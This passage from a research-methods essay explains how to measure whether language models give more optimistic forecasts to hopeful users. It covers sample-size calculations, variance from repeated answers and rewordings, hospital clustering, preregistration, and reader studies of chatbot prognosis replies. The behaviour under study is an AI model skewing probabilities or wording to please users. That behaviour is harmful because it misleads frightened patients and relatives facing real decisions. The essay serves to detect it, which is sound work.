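The standard deviation of 10 is only a guess. In *OptimismBench*, the paired-sum scores of individual scenarios had standard deviations between 6.4 and 11.9 points, depending on the model. If differences between hopeful and fearful users vary by similar amounts, detecting a 2-point shift would take about 80 to 280 pairs. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

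### Repeats, rewordings and clusters

Researchers also need to know how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in a positive way ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative way ("Does X not work for Y?"). The conclusions agreed in 72.0% of pairs. Two answers to the same positive question agreed only 76.2% of the time, so the change in framing lowered agreement by just 4.2 percentage points.

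The remaining 4.2-point difference was statistically clear, but its cause is less certain because the comparison pairs used identical wording, while the framed pairs differed in both wording and direction. Rewording a question without changing its direction might also have lowered agreement a little. A better comparison would use two positive questions with different wording.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces random variation, but it doesn't replace additional scenarios. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the true shift varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the difference within a pair is

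τ² + 2σ²/k

where k is the number of answers to each version. The table shows what is needed to detect an average shift of 2 points when σ is 9 and τ is 5.

| Answers per version | Scenarios needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 367 | 734 |
| 5 | 113 | 1,130 |
| 20 | 65 | 2,600 |

Five answers per version is a reasonable compromise if good scenarios take longer to write than answers take to collect. Treating repeated answers as separate scenarios understates the standard error. With 20 scenarios and 50 answers to each version, a researcher who counted 1,000 independent pairs would calculate a standard error of 0.43 points, when the correct figure is about 1.2 points.

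Each scenario should also appear in several wordings, because some of the models in the diabetes study reacted differently when the researchers merely rephrased the costs. The test should word the facts as carefully as the hope, since a model may treat "the condom broke" differently from "she says the condom broke". *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares how far models move their probabilities when new information comes as a fact or as somebody's claim, and reports finding no earlier study that did so. It also cites research in which reasoning models tended towards extreme probabilities. A forecast of 98% has little room to rise, so the test should include scenarios with answers near 50%.

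Patients may also be clustered by hospital. Those in the same hospital share doctors, equipment and admission policies, so their forecast errors are likely to be similar. With m patients from each hospital and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the required sample rises from 784 patients to about 1,530.

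A single event can also affect many outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election that affects the answers to many political questions. A severe flu season or a new drug could do the same in medicine, making a well-calibrated model's forecasts look too optimistic one winter and too pessimistic the next. Testing the model in several separate periods makes these chance effects easier to recognise.

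The design allows so many comparisons that chance alone can produce a finding. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level and no skew exists, the probability that at least one appears skewed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers should therefore publish their plan before they see any results, a practice called preregistration. The plan should name the model version, the prompts, the main measure of skew and the outcome that counts as better for the user. It should also say how they will treat refusals and missing patients, and when they will stop collecting data.

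### What readers take from the whole reply

Researchers can detect misleading wording around a fair number by showing lay readers the complete reply and asking, "Out of 100 patients like this one, how many do you think will be alive in three months?" The readers should not know the outcome or what the model estimated in other conversations. This method also works for replies that contain no number.

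Some people misread even a plain probability, so a second group of readers should see only the number. Suppose 25% of patients like the father survive for three months, and the chatbot estimates 30%. Readers who see only "30%" put his chance of surviving that long at 36% on average, and those who see the full reply put it at 48%. The readers of the full reply are therefore 23 points too hopeful on average. The chatbot's estimate accounts for 5 of those points, the way people read a bare number for 6, and the rest of the reply for 12.

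Readers' answers vary widely. If the standard deviation is 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between the two groups takes about 250 readers in each. The study also needs replies to many different cases, because testing a single reply can show only how people understand that reply.

Researchers could use another language model instead of human readers, as Yun and colleagues did when they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the direction of each answer. This is much cheaper, but a model may rate "a real chance" differently than a frightened relative would, so researchers would first need to compare its ratings with those of human readers. Ideally, some of those readers would have a seriously ill relative, because people who badly want good news may notice different parts of a reply.

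It also helps to ask readers what they would do, such as whether they would call a hospice this week or wait for the next scan. Two replies may lead readers to the same estimate of 30% but to different decisions, because of skew in the advice.
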